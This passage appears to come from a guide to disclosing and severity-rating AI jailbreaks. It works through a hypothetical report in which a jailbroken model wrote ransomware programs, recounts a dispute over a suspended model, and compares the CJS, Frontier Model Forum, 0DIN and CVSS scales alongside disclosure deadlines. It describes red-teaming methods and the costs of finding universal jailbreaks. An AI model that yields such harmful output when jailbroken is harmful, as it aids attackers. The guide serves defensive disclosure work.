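Halloran imagined an attacker who could program a little and had an ordinary API account. For each of the 8 kinds of task on which the jailbreak had worked, she spent two hours looking for equivalent help. She used search engines, public documentation, free security tools and an open-weight model on her own computer, which she asked plainly, without a jailbreak. (Where her email says "other models not tested", it means that she didn't try the jailbreak on them.)

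A malware analyst then compared the answers with what she had found. He judged that an attacker could have got 25 of them elsewhere in the same two hours:

| Kind of task | Harmful answers | Available elsewhere | Beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ransomware) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 25 | 9 |

The most important finding therefore covers only 3 of the 8 kinds of task where the jailbreak worked. Northmoor still needs to know about the other 5, because the jailbreak got past its safeguards there too and a future model might give better answers. But if Halloran had reported only "8 of 10 kinds of task", she would have made the jailbreak sound more useful to an attacker than it was.

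The jailbreak produced something new in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%. On the three important tasks, it did so in 9 of 15, or 60%. The 60% figure is probably too high, because Halloran chose those tasks after seeing the results. She should give Northmoor both figures and explain how she got them.

She should also describe the gain itself in the encrypted attachment:

> For task 2, I searched public sources for two hours and found fragments that an experienced programmer would have to join together. Four of the model's five answers were complete programs. A malware analyst, judging blind, estimated that they would save a beginner about a week. Neither of us ran them.

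The analyst didn't know which model or method had produced the answers, so Halloran could still truthfully write that she had told nobody else about the flaw. If he had known, she would have had to mention him in the email.

Halloran's comparison has weaknesses. She did the searching herself, though someone with no stake in the result would have been better. She may have stopped too soon, and a poor search makes the jailbreak look more valuable. The analyst may also have recognised the model's writing style. Halloran can partly make up for these weaknesses by listing her searches and tools in the attachment, so that Northmoor's staff can try to do better in the same two hours.

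### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a jailbreak had given attackers anything new. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted partners to use in defensive work. Amazon researchers found a technique that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

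Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the finding, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

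The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had only 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

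Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the technique, although it wasn't clear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company. Evidence of real use would have made the case more urgent, but it wouldn't have shown that the technique was better than the tools the group already had.

Anthropic's defence depended on what was already possible without the technique. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it had seen the technique find a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

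Anthropic later said that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named in the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the capabilities unique to Mythos.

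The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. The return to service doesn't prove that Anthropic was right about the baseline, because the company had also changed the safeguards.

The comparison with weaker models is only Anthropic's account, since the company chose the models and ran the tests itself. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Even if CAISI confirmed this, it wouldn't show what the technique added to attackers' existing tools.

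Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, gave the company some independent support. Willison quotes her as saying that the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. In his account, she thought it absurd to treat the result as a dangerous jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, said on 26 June that the severity remained contested.

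Even if Anthropic's results are correct, they show only that the answers in the report added little, not how much more someone could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. To find out, testers would need to try the technique on vulnerabilities that the weaker models miss. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test in its account.

This is a reason for the reporter to include at least one task that other models can't do. If the jailbroken model fails at it too, the company has good evidence that the gain is small. If such a task would be too dangerous for an outsider to try, the reporter should ask the company to test it.

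### Baselines change over time

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software, to show how much the date of a finding matters. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have given attackers a powerful new capability. A jailbroken model that finds it today adds no capability, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it, so the same output is now rated CJS-0.

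*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which a model gives a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Although the jailbreak bypassed the model's safeguards, it rates CJS-0 because the demonstration comes from ordinary tutorials.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly warns that a capability that seems advanced today may become commonplace in defensive work. Halloran made her comparison before 7 December 2026, and a new open-weight model could match several of her nine answers before the embargo ends in March. If one does, she should tell Northmoor and correct the figure before publishing. Northmoor would then have less reason to hurry, but it couldn't fairly claim that the report had been trivial when it arrived.

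The gain can also grow if Northmoor puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards, because the jailbreak may then produce answers that no other tool can match. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw, it should repeat the comparison before a major upgrade.

OpenAI's example of an excluded jailbreak is one that returns information "easily findable via search engines". This implies a narrower baseline than Anthropic's, because it doesn't mention what other models can do. If rival chatbots would give an answer that no search engine can find, the answer might show no gain on Anthropic's scale but wouldn't match OpenAI's example. A reporter writing to OpenAI should therefore list search engine results separately from other models' results.

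The word "easily" also matters, because a fact on the first page of search results is easy to find, but one buried in a 400-page technical manual may not be.

### Which comparisons are fair

A company could excuse almost any flaw by comparing its model with other jailbroken models. Two companies could each say that their jailbroken model is no worse than the other's, and neither would have a reason to fix anything. This is plausible, since Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards partly by saying that they made its risks comparable to those of models already in use.

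A fairer baseline includes what other companies' models will do when someone asks plainly, but not what they will do only after a jailbreak. Anthropic met this standard in its June statement when it said that other models had needed no bypass. Open-weight models need different treatment because people can remove their safeguards and share altered versions that the developer can't recall. If an altered version is already easy to download, attackers have it and it belongs in the baseline. The reporter should list it separately so that the company can see how much of the baseline depends on it.

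Even if everything in a dangerous answer is already public, that is a weak reason to dismiss it, because collecting scattered facts, discarding the wrong ones and ordering the rest can take an expert weeks. Mitchell says that Anthropic counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task as a gain. The timed comparison also reflects this. In Halloran's task 5, every fact was public, but she couldn't assemble them into a usable answer within two hours. The analyst was right to count those three answers.

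The time limit is still somewhat arbitrary. With two days for each task, Halloran might have matched all nine answers, and a patient attacker has more than two days. She should state the limit whenever she reports the result, as in "not available elsewhere within two hours", because a reader may otherwise think the information exists nowhere else.

Comparing a flaw with existing means makes less sense when the victim is the user or the harm lies in the answer itself. The comparison matters for attackers because they can choose between tools. A distressed person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot isn't making that choice, and the advice is just as harmful if another chatbot would have given it. Similarly, if a model reveals someone's medical record, a copy elsewhere doesn't excuse the new disclosure. For these flaws, the reporter should describe the harm and leave out the comparison.

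### When the reporter can't measure the gain

Outsiders often can't make a proper comparison. They may not know a specialist, and collecting baseline material could mean gathering instructions that are dangerous or illegal to hold. Even a careful comparison of answers leaves out how attackers operate and what damage they could do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that measuring a model's capabilities isn't enough without considering both.

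Nobody should search for better weapon instructions to fill in a severity field. For chemical and biological findings, the reporter should leave the comparison with existing means to the company or a government body with the right specialists.

But a company that makes the comparison alone has an interest in finding that the flaw adds little. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for jailbreak incidents. The two agencies would reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry and judge whether it enables something severe that was otherwise out of reach. With such a process, the US government would have had its own comparison in the Fable 5 dispute. Until one exists, the reporter can ask the company which baseline it used and when, and who judged the results.

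"Unknown" is an acceptable answer. Security researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for that option in fields that need specialist knowledge, and others suggested asking reporters for their best assessment. An email can include both, as long as the reporter makes clear which parts they checked. Someone who had found a cyber jailbreak but had no specialist to consult could write:

> I don't know how much the model's answer adds to what is already available. I searched for about 30 minutes on 3 December and found general explanations, but nothing as complete. I did not test other models, and I am not a malware specialist. My best guess is that the answer would help a beginner more than an expert. Could you ask a specialist to compare it with existing tools, and tell me which tools and models they used?

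For a weapon, the reporter should write less:

> I don't know how much the flaw adds beyond the baseline. I have not searched for similar instructions because doing so could be dangerous, so the gain is unassessed and may not be zero.

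## Ease of attack, breadth and the overall severity rating

Nine of the answers Ruth Halloran got from Model X gave an attacker something new. Northmoor also needs to know how hard the jailbreak is to use, how many tasks and products it affects, and how soon someone else is likely to find it. A jailbreak that only an expert can use is less dangerous than one a teenager can copy from a forum, even if both produce the same ransomware.

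### Ease of attack

*Ease of attack* is the skill, time, money and access an attacker needs to turn knowledge of the flaw into harm. It doesn't include the work of discovering the method, which the attacker is assumed to have already. In Anthropic's draft CJS scale, the same measure is called "ease of weaponization".

The skill that matters here is skill with AI models. Knowledge of hacking comes under capability gain, and Anthropic points out that a finding can score high on one and low on the other. One jailbreak might take months of practice with prompts but produce a program that a beginner can run. Another might work for anyone who can copy and paste, but produce notes that only a malware specialist can use. "Easy to exploit" could describe either, so the reporter should list the parts separately. Halloran's attachment has these entries:

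| Part | Halloran's entry |
|---|---|
| Skill with models | Enough to follow the written method |
| Time | About five minutes for each answer |
| Cost | Less than $10 in API fees for all 100 attempts |
| Account | Ordinary API account, open to anyone with a payment card |
| Special access | None |
| Work left for the attacker | Unknown, because nobody has run the programs |

She also notes that Northmoor didn't suspend her account during the five days of testing. An attacker who loses an account after every few attempts has to keep opening new ones, which takes time and money. A reporter who tested with special access, such as an account with relaxed cyber safeguards, must say so because an ordinary attacker might get only refusals.

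The number of tries matters too. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reproduces Anthropic's short description of this axis, in which a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. Of the 8 kinds of task on which Halloran's jailbreak worked, the least reliable succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts. At that rate, an attacker has an 84% chance of getting a harmful answer within two tries.

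Getting an answer that goes beyond the baseline can take longer. For task 7, 2 of the 5 attempts produced one, so an attacker would need two or three tries on average. Five attempts are too few to establish an exact rate, but the jailbreak is clearly easy to use.

Halloran can't fill in the last row of the table because Anthropic measures the effort needed to reach a working attack, and she rightly didn't test whether the ransomware works. Northmoor's staff can test it on an isolated computer and complete the rating.

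### Breadth

*Breadth* is how many kinds of harmful task, models or products the same flaw affects. The reporter should count each of the three separately.

To measure breadth, the reporter should choose tasks from the company's list of prohibited uses before testing. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 has nine headings, ranging from destructive attacks to interference with the internet's backbone. One task from each of several headings is better evidence of breadth than ten variations on ransomware. If the reporter draws the tasks at random from a long list, the results can also be used to estimate the success rate for the whole list. With 8 successes in 10 random tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 49% to 94%. This estimate isn't valid if the reporter picked tasks that seemed likely to work.

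Anthropic gives a technique 0 for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability. It also notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. A ransomware gang has to break into a network, spread through it, avoid detection and lock the files. If one jailbreak helps with all of these, the gang doesn't have to look for another tool.

Halloran should give two figures for this axis. Her jailbreak got past the safeguards on 8 kinds of task but went beyond the baseline on only 3. Anthropic calls the axis "breadth of capability gain", which suggests 3, but describes it as the number of tasks on which the technique works, which suggests 8.

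Testing other models takes less work. The reporter can try one or two harmless stand-in tasks, with five attempts and five controls on each model. It makes sense to start with other versions from the same company, which may share the same safeguards, and then try one model from each of several competitors whose terms allow it. The report should name the models that resisted as well as those that failed. Halloran tested no other models, so she writes "not tested", which does not mean "not affected".

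A reporter generally shouldn't test a jailbreak on another company's product without permission. If a travel company's chatbot runs on Model X, Halloran can name the chatbot in the report and let Northmoor check whether the jailbreak works there. Severity also depends on what the product can do. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak poses quite different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own.

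Reporters often call a broad jailbreak "universal", but people set different thresholds for the term. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in one domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Halloran's jailbreak meets that threshold if she counts kinds of task (8 of 10) but not if she counts attempts (34 of 50), so her email gives the counts and leaves the word out.

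### Discoverability

*Discoverability* is how easily someone else could find or obtain the method. On CJS, a method gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. Mitchell describes a middle step for methods that a tester could find with standard effort. A method that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

The reporter can record how long the discovery took, what it cost and what they knew beforehand, even though they can't know who else is looking. Halloran spent about 12 hours over four evenings, with an ordinary account and no training in testing models. If she had started from a published jailbreak, she would need to say so, because others could do the same.

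For comparison with those 12 hours, professional testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random combinations alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, so an attacker could find one without much expertise.

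FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using a basic set of published techniques, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A failed search shows that a jailbreak is hard to find with the techniques tried, but someone with a new idea may still find one quickly.

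### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic drafted CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the dispute that led to Fable 5's suspension showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

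The level depends on four axes:

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level answers, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | One vulnerability | Many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
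| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, or a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential | Public, or almost as easy to find |

The assessor works through them in this order:

1. Score capability gain. If it is 0, stop and rate the finding CJS-0.
2. Score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the sum into a provisional level, using Anthropic's table.
4. Decide whether to raise the level. The assessor can't lower it.

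Anthropic gives three non-exhaustive examples of reasons to raise the level. A single answer, such as one that reveals an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, may be dangerous enough to need a response by itself. The company may have no quick fix because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model. Or the jailbreak may combine with another unfixed flaw to create a much greater risk.

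The stop at 0 prevents a harmless trick from getting a high rating just because it is well known. Above 0, however, high scores on the other axes can make up for a small gain. A jailbreak that saves a beginner an afternoon could get the same rating as one that gives experts a new kind of attack but is narrow and hard to use. The company can partly correct for this by using its power to raise a level.

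CJS also has no axis for whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. The reporter should include any evidence that they are beside the rating, since it may matter more than the score.

### Publishing the method raises its severity

A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if the reporter posts the method online. Posting it makes the jailbreak more severe because anyone can then use it, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

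Scoring public jailbreaks higher is a reasonable way to measure the danger today, but it could penalise people who keep a flaw private. Suppose Northmoor receives Halloran's report on the same day that someone posts an equally powerful jailbreak on social media. The public jailbreak gets the higher score and probably the first fix, which is fair. But if public jailbreaks keep appearing, Halloran's could stay at the back of the queue for months, even though someone else might find it in 12 hours.

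Anthropic's rule combines how hard a method is to find with whether its finder is keeping it private. Halloran can separate the two by asking Northmoor for one rating while the method is private and another for the day it becomes public. Northmoor should plan its work around the second rating if an independent discovery seems likely. Anthropic also doesn't define who counts as a "trusted" reporter. A company could reasonably trust a long-standing partner to keep quiet more than it trusts a stranger.

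This is a reason to keep the method out of any publication if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Announcing that a jailbreak exists and how the company responded affects discoverability much less, provided the announcement contains no hint that would shorten someone's search.

### Writing the rating for the sample case

"Critical" is a poor severity rating without a scale or reasons. The triager can only accept it or reject it, and may suspect the reporter of exaggerating. A useful rating takes each axis in turn and gives the evidence, the reporter's confidence and the fact that would change it. Halloran could put this in attachment A:

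> I rated severity as of 7 December 2026 on the axes of Anthropic's draft CJS scale. **Capability gain** is moderate for a beginner and not shown for an expert. An analyst estimated that the ransomware answers would save a beginner about a week. My confidence is medium because only one analyst judged the answers and nobody ran the programs, and I would lower this rating if the programs don't work. **Breadth** is high for getting past your safeguards (8 of 10 kinds of task) and moderate for new capability (3 of 10). My confidence is high for these tasks and low for others. If the jailbreak works on other companies' models, I would treat it as broader. **Ease of attack** is high because the jailbreak needs an ordinary account and usually works within two tries. My confidence is high, but I would lower this rating if you now detect and suspend accounts that use it. **Discoverability** has the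 lowest rating while the method is private and the highest if anyone publishes it. The method took me about 12 hours to find, so I have low confidence that it will stay private.

Halloran's finding is above CJS-0 because the capability gain isn't zero. She gives no total score because the program is untested, and a number would make her evidence look more exact than it is. If Northmoor uses the scale, its staff can use her reasons to score each axis and then look up the level.

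None of Anthropic's three reasons for raising the level clearly applies. The ransomware doesn't reveal a new vulnerability, and Halloran has suggested a possible fix. Only Northmoor knows whether her jailbreak could combine with another open flaw, so she can ask it to check.

### How other scales would treat the same jailbreak

The closest alternative to CJS is the newer Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so Halloran shouldn't base her rating on it.

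Halloran's jailbreak might still score well on scope. It would score 3 if the same method works for two unrelated kinds of cyber work among her tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A jailbreak gets the top score for ease of deployment if it lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort. Halloran has shown only that Model X writes dangerous text and programs, so a 3 would be hard to justify.

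The two scales differ most on discovery. According to Tom's Hardware, a 0 from the Forum means that finding the jailbreak takes a lot of computing power, privileged access or special infrastructure. Halloran needed none of these, so her jailbreak would probably score above 0 even while she kept the method secret. The Forum's rule seems better for deciding what to fix, because someone else could find the same flaw even if she told no one.

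The Forum also treats capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should stop a trivial jailbreak from getting a higher severity rating just because it is easy to use and well publicized. The Forum says that ordinary measures, such as the platform's policies, should still deal with a flaw that scores 0 for gain.

CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, is a poor fit for Halloran's jailbreak. It scores damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems from 0 to 10. The jailbreak does no such damage to Northmoor's systems, so it would score 0. Someone could argue for a much higher score by counting the computers that the ransomware might lock, but that would rate the ransomware rather than the flaw in Model X.

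Even for software, a CVSS base score is a weak guide to what needs fixing first. Resilient Cyber says the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability and whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines and now uses a decision method that accounts for more context. To use any jailbreak score, Halloran's reader would need similar context, such as which products run on Model X and what they can do.

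Microsoft has its own severity table for AI flaws. According to Kumari in *Explained* (2026), it generally judges a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action. Halloran used the API with no tools connected, so her jailbreak produced only text. By Microsoft's standard, her finding looks minor unless the same jailbreak also works on an agent that can act. This approach makes sense for a company protecting its customers' systems, but it could miss the danger to anyone else attacked with the ransomware. Anyone reporting to Microsoft should read its current table and begin the report with any unauthorised access or automated action.

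Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

$$\text{score}=10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD)$$

$BV$ is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it affects. $RT$ measures how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects, and $FD$ measures how fully the model produces the prohibited content. All four range from 0 to 1.

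Halloran tested one model from one company, and it failed. If a scorer used only her results, $BV$ and $BM$ would both be 1 and together contribute 4 points. If she had also tested one model from each of four other companies, and all four had resisted, both values would be 0.2 and together contribute 0.8 points. The score would fall by 3.2 points even though the flaw in Model X was the same. 0DIN would presumably test other models itself before scoring the flaw.

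The formula doesn't account for existing tools, ease of attack or discoverability, so a model that recites prohibited but widely available instructions could score highly. It is also unclear how well 0DIN's tests would suit a cyber jailbreak. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright among the categories they cover, but doesn't mention cyberattacks.

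Since these scales measure different things, a reporter shouldn't convert a score from one into another. A 0DIN score of 7 out of 10, for example, doesn't correspond to any CJS level. The reporter can give each company the same facts and let it apply its own scale.

### When the reporter and the company disagree

A higher rating may bring the reporter a larger reward, a faster fix and more attention, but the company has reasons to prefer a lower one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Companies also grade most reports themselves, often against rubrics that outsiders can't see, and a flaw that one company puts in its top category might be of little interest to another.

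Good contacts with developers don't solve this problem. Gleave says that the developers FAR.AI works with listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper find and report jailbreaks, so they have an interest in higher ratings, but their complaint about hidden rubrics is valid whichever side is right in a given case.

In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Resilient Cyber calls the jailbreak "alleged", and its severity rating could vary widely depending on the details. If the method was public and worked on many kinds of attack, it would resemble one of Anthropic's CJS-4 examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. If the answers contained nothing that attackers couldn't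 get elsewhere, it would be rated CJS-0.

Screenshots of harmful-looking answers couldn't establish how severe a jailbreak is. The answers might not even be from Fable 5, because an older model answers some blocked requests. Resilient Cyber's author got a response from Claude Opus 4.8 this way while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

FAR.AI didn't find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, which is some evidence against a simple one. But it published its results on 29 July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier, so they don't show what was possible in June. A fair rating of Pliny's claim would need the success rate, a control run, a record of which model gave each answer and a comparison with existing tools. Without those, the claim is more accurately rated "unconfirmed" than "critical" or "harmless".

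Under CJS, a company can raise the severity level above the one set by the sum of the scores, but can't lower it. However, the company also chooses the scores. If it gives capability gain a 0, the finding is informational regardless of the other axes. A reporter who disagrees with a CJS rating should therefore ask about the capability gain score first.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to check whether a finding deserves a high rating. A reporter who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics, which would expose a habit of rating flaws too low. In the longer term, they would like an independent organisation to grade reports for the whole industry.

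Resilient Cyber similarly argues that people will doubt a scale if the companies it applies to also control it. It suggests developing a shared scale through an established industry group, such as the security non-profit OWASP. The author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so the recommendation isn't neutral. But the concern also applies to the Forum, whose members are AI companies.

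Companies have some good reasons to use discretion in severity ratings and to keep some of their criteria private. A fixed rubric can miss an unusual danger, which is why Anthropic lets assessors raise a level. Reporters could also adjust their tests to reach a known threshold when the flaw is no more serious. The strongest case for secrecy is in biology, where a rubric that explains exactly what makes an answer useful could help someone improve a weapon.

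A company should still publish at least part of its severity scale. Anthropic has published its axes and levels for cyber jailbreaks without publishing a working attack. For biology, a company could publish the general criteria and show the detailed test questions only to vetted specialists, including whoever hears an appeal. An appeal should decide only how severe the flaw is and leave the fix to the company, because an outside expert may not know how a new classifier would affect ordinary users.

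Most companies don't yet offer such an appeal, but a reporter can still ask for the reasons. If Northmoor rated Halloran's finding "low" without explanation, she could write:

> Thank you for the rating. Could you tell me which scale you used and how you scored each part? I rated the capability gain higher because four of the ransomware answers were complete programs, and I found nothing comparable in two hours of searching. If your staff found the same help elsewhere or the programs don't work, please let me know and I will correct my report. If we still disagree, would you accept a written opinion from a malware specialist we both choose?

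If Northmoor replies that the programs don't run, Halloran should lower her rating, even if that makes the finding less impressive. If it replies only that "low" is its final decision, she should keep her own rating and record Northmoor's beside it, with the date and any reasons it gave.

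## Where the 90-day embargo comes from and whether it suits AI models

Ruth Halloran asked Northmoor for 90 days because that is the customary period in software security. The custom comes mainly from Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in other companies' products since 2014. Nobody chose the number with language models in mind. In November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would cut its deadline to 30 days by 2028.

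### How Project Zero arrived at 90 days

Project Zero (2019) writes that, before setting deadlines, its researchers let each company decide when a flaw became public for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and companies never fixed some of the flaws. A company that controlled the date had little reason to hurry. The team wanted a date that held whether or not the company was ready, and it describes its deadlines as an attempt to be ambitious, fair and realistic. It doesn't give a calculation for choosing 90 days rather than 60 or 120.

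The 90 days lasted, but the team kept changing the rules around them:

| Period | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | After 90 days, or when a fix is widely available if that is sooner; from 2015, up to 14 extra days for a fix that is nearly ready |
| 2020 | On day 90, even if the company fixes the flaw earlier |
| 2021 to November 2026 | 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
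| From November 2026 | On day 90, fixed or not |
| From 2 February 2027 | On day 60, fixed or not |
| From 3 January 2028 | On day 30, fixed or not |

Under Project Zero's 2020 rule, a company that fixed a flaw on day 20 had the same publication date as one that needed all 90 days (Willis, 2020). In 2021, the team added 30 days after a fix to give users time to install it (Willis, 2021). In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.

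In July 2025, Project Zero began naming the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry on the team's public list shows only that it reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the 90 days end on 28 January 2027. Someone reporting a jailbreak can also publish these basic facts early and withhold the technical details.

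The 2026 change is a response to language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team thinks attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Attackers can also turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another month protects nobody. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with each company about whether a flaw counts as fixed.

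The new deadline is the same regardless of severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the team's explanation that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. Project Zero still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, details that someone else has published, and companies that ask it to publish. Hardware flaws may occasionally get more time.

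### CERT/CC's 45 days

CERT/CC's deadline is half as long and much older. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days as the default. The group admits that this can be hard for a large organisation, but argues that an even shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It also says that announcing flaws gratuitously, without evidence of attacks, may not serve public safety.

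CERT/CC will usually publish sooner if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It allows more time when the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. A reporter who turns to CERT/CC after a company fails to reply should mention any publication date they have already proposed, because CERT/CC may otherwise aim to publish on day 45.

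### Whether deadlines make companies faster

Companies usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google: Vendors Accelerate Bug Fixes to Just 52 Days* reports that the average time to fix a flaw found by Project Zero fell from 80 days to 52 in about three years.

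These figures show that companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but they don't show that the deadline made companies faster, because Project Zero has no comparable set of flaws that it reported without one. Google also warned that companies may treat Project Zero's reports as special cases, because they trust the team and know it will publish.

Arora and colleagues (2010) came closer to measuring the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to study how publishing a flaw affected the time companies took to patch it. At any given moment, a company that hadn't released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Companies also released patches faster for severe flaws and more slowly for flaws that CERT/CC hadn't disclosed.

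That last result means Northmoor may take Halloran's deadline less seriously than one from CERT/CC or Google, because it doesn't know her. The study also measured what happened after publication, not how companies responded to a date in an email, and its data came from software in the early 2000s. It supports setting a date but doesn't show how much faster Northmoor will work because of one.

A long embargo is riskier if other people are likely to find the flaw. *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* (Mayersen, 2019) describes a study of more than 4,300 software vulnerabilities. Someone else independently found 14% of the Android vulnerabilities within 60 days and 20% within 90, so the third month of secrecy added 6 percentage points to the share found by someone else. The rate is probably higher now. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it receives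 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though some of that increase may reflect more reports overall.

A deadline can also be too short. Companies told Project Zero that, while they were still improving their repair process, a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The companies might also fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones from other people, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a similar objection from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

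### How long AI companies give other people

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to find flaws in other organisations' software, but they disagree about how long those organisations should have to fix a flaw before it is disclosed publicly.

Anthropic sets dates. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. It generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days after a patch. It may make several exceptions:

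- 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress and asks for them
- 7 days in total if attackers are already using the flaw, with a possible 7 more
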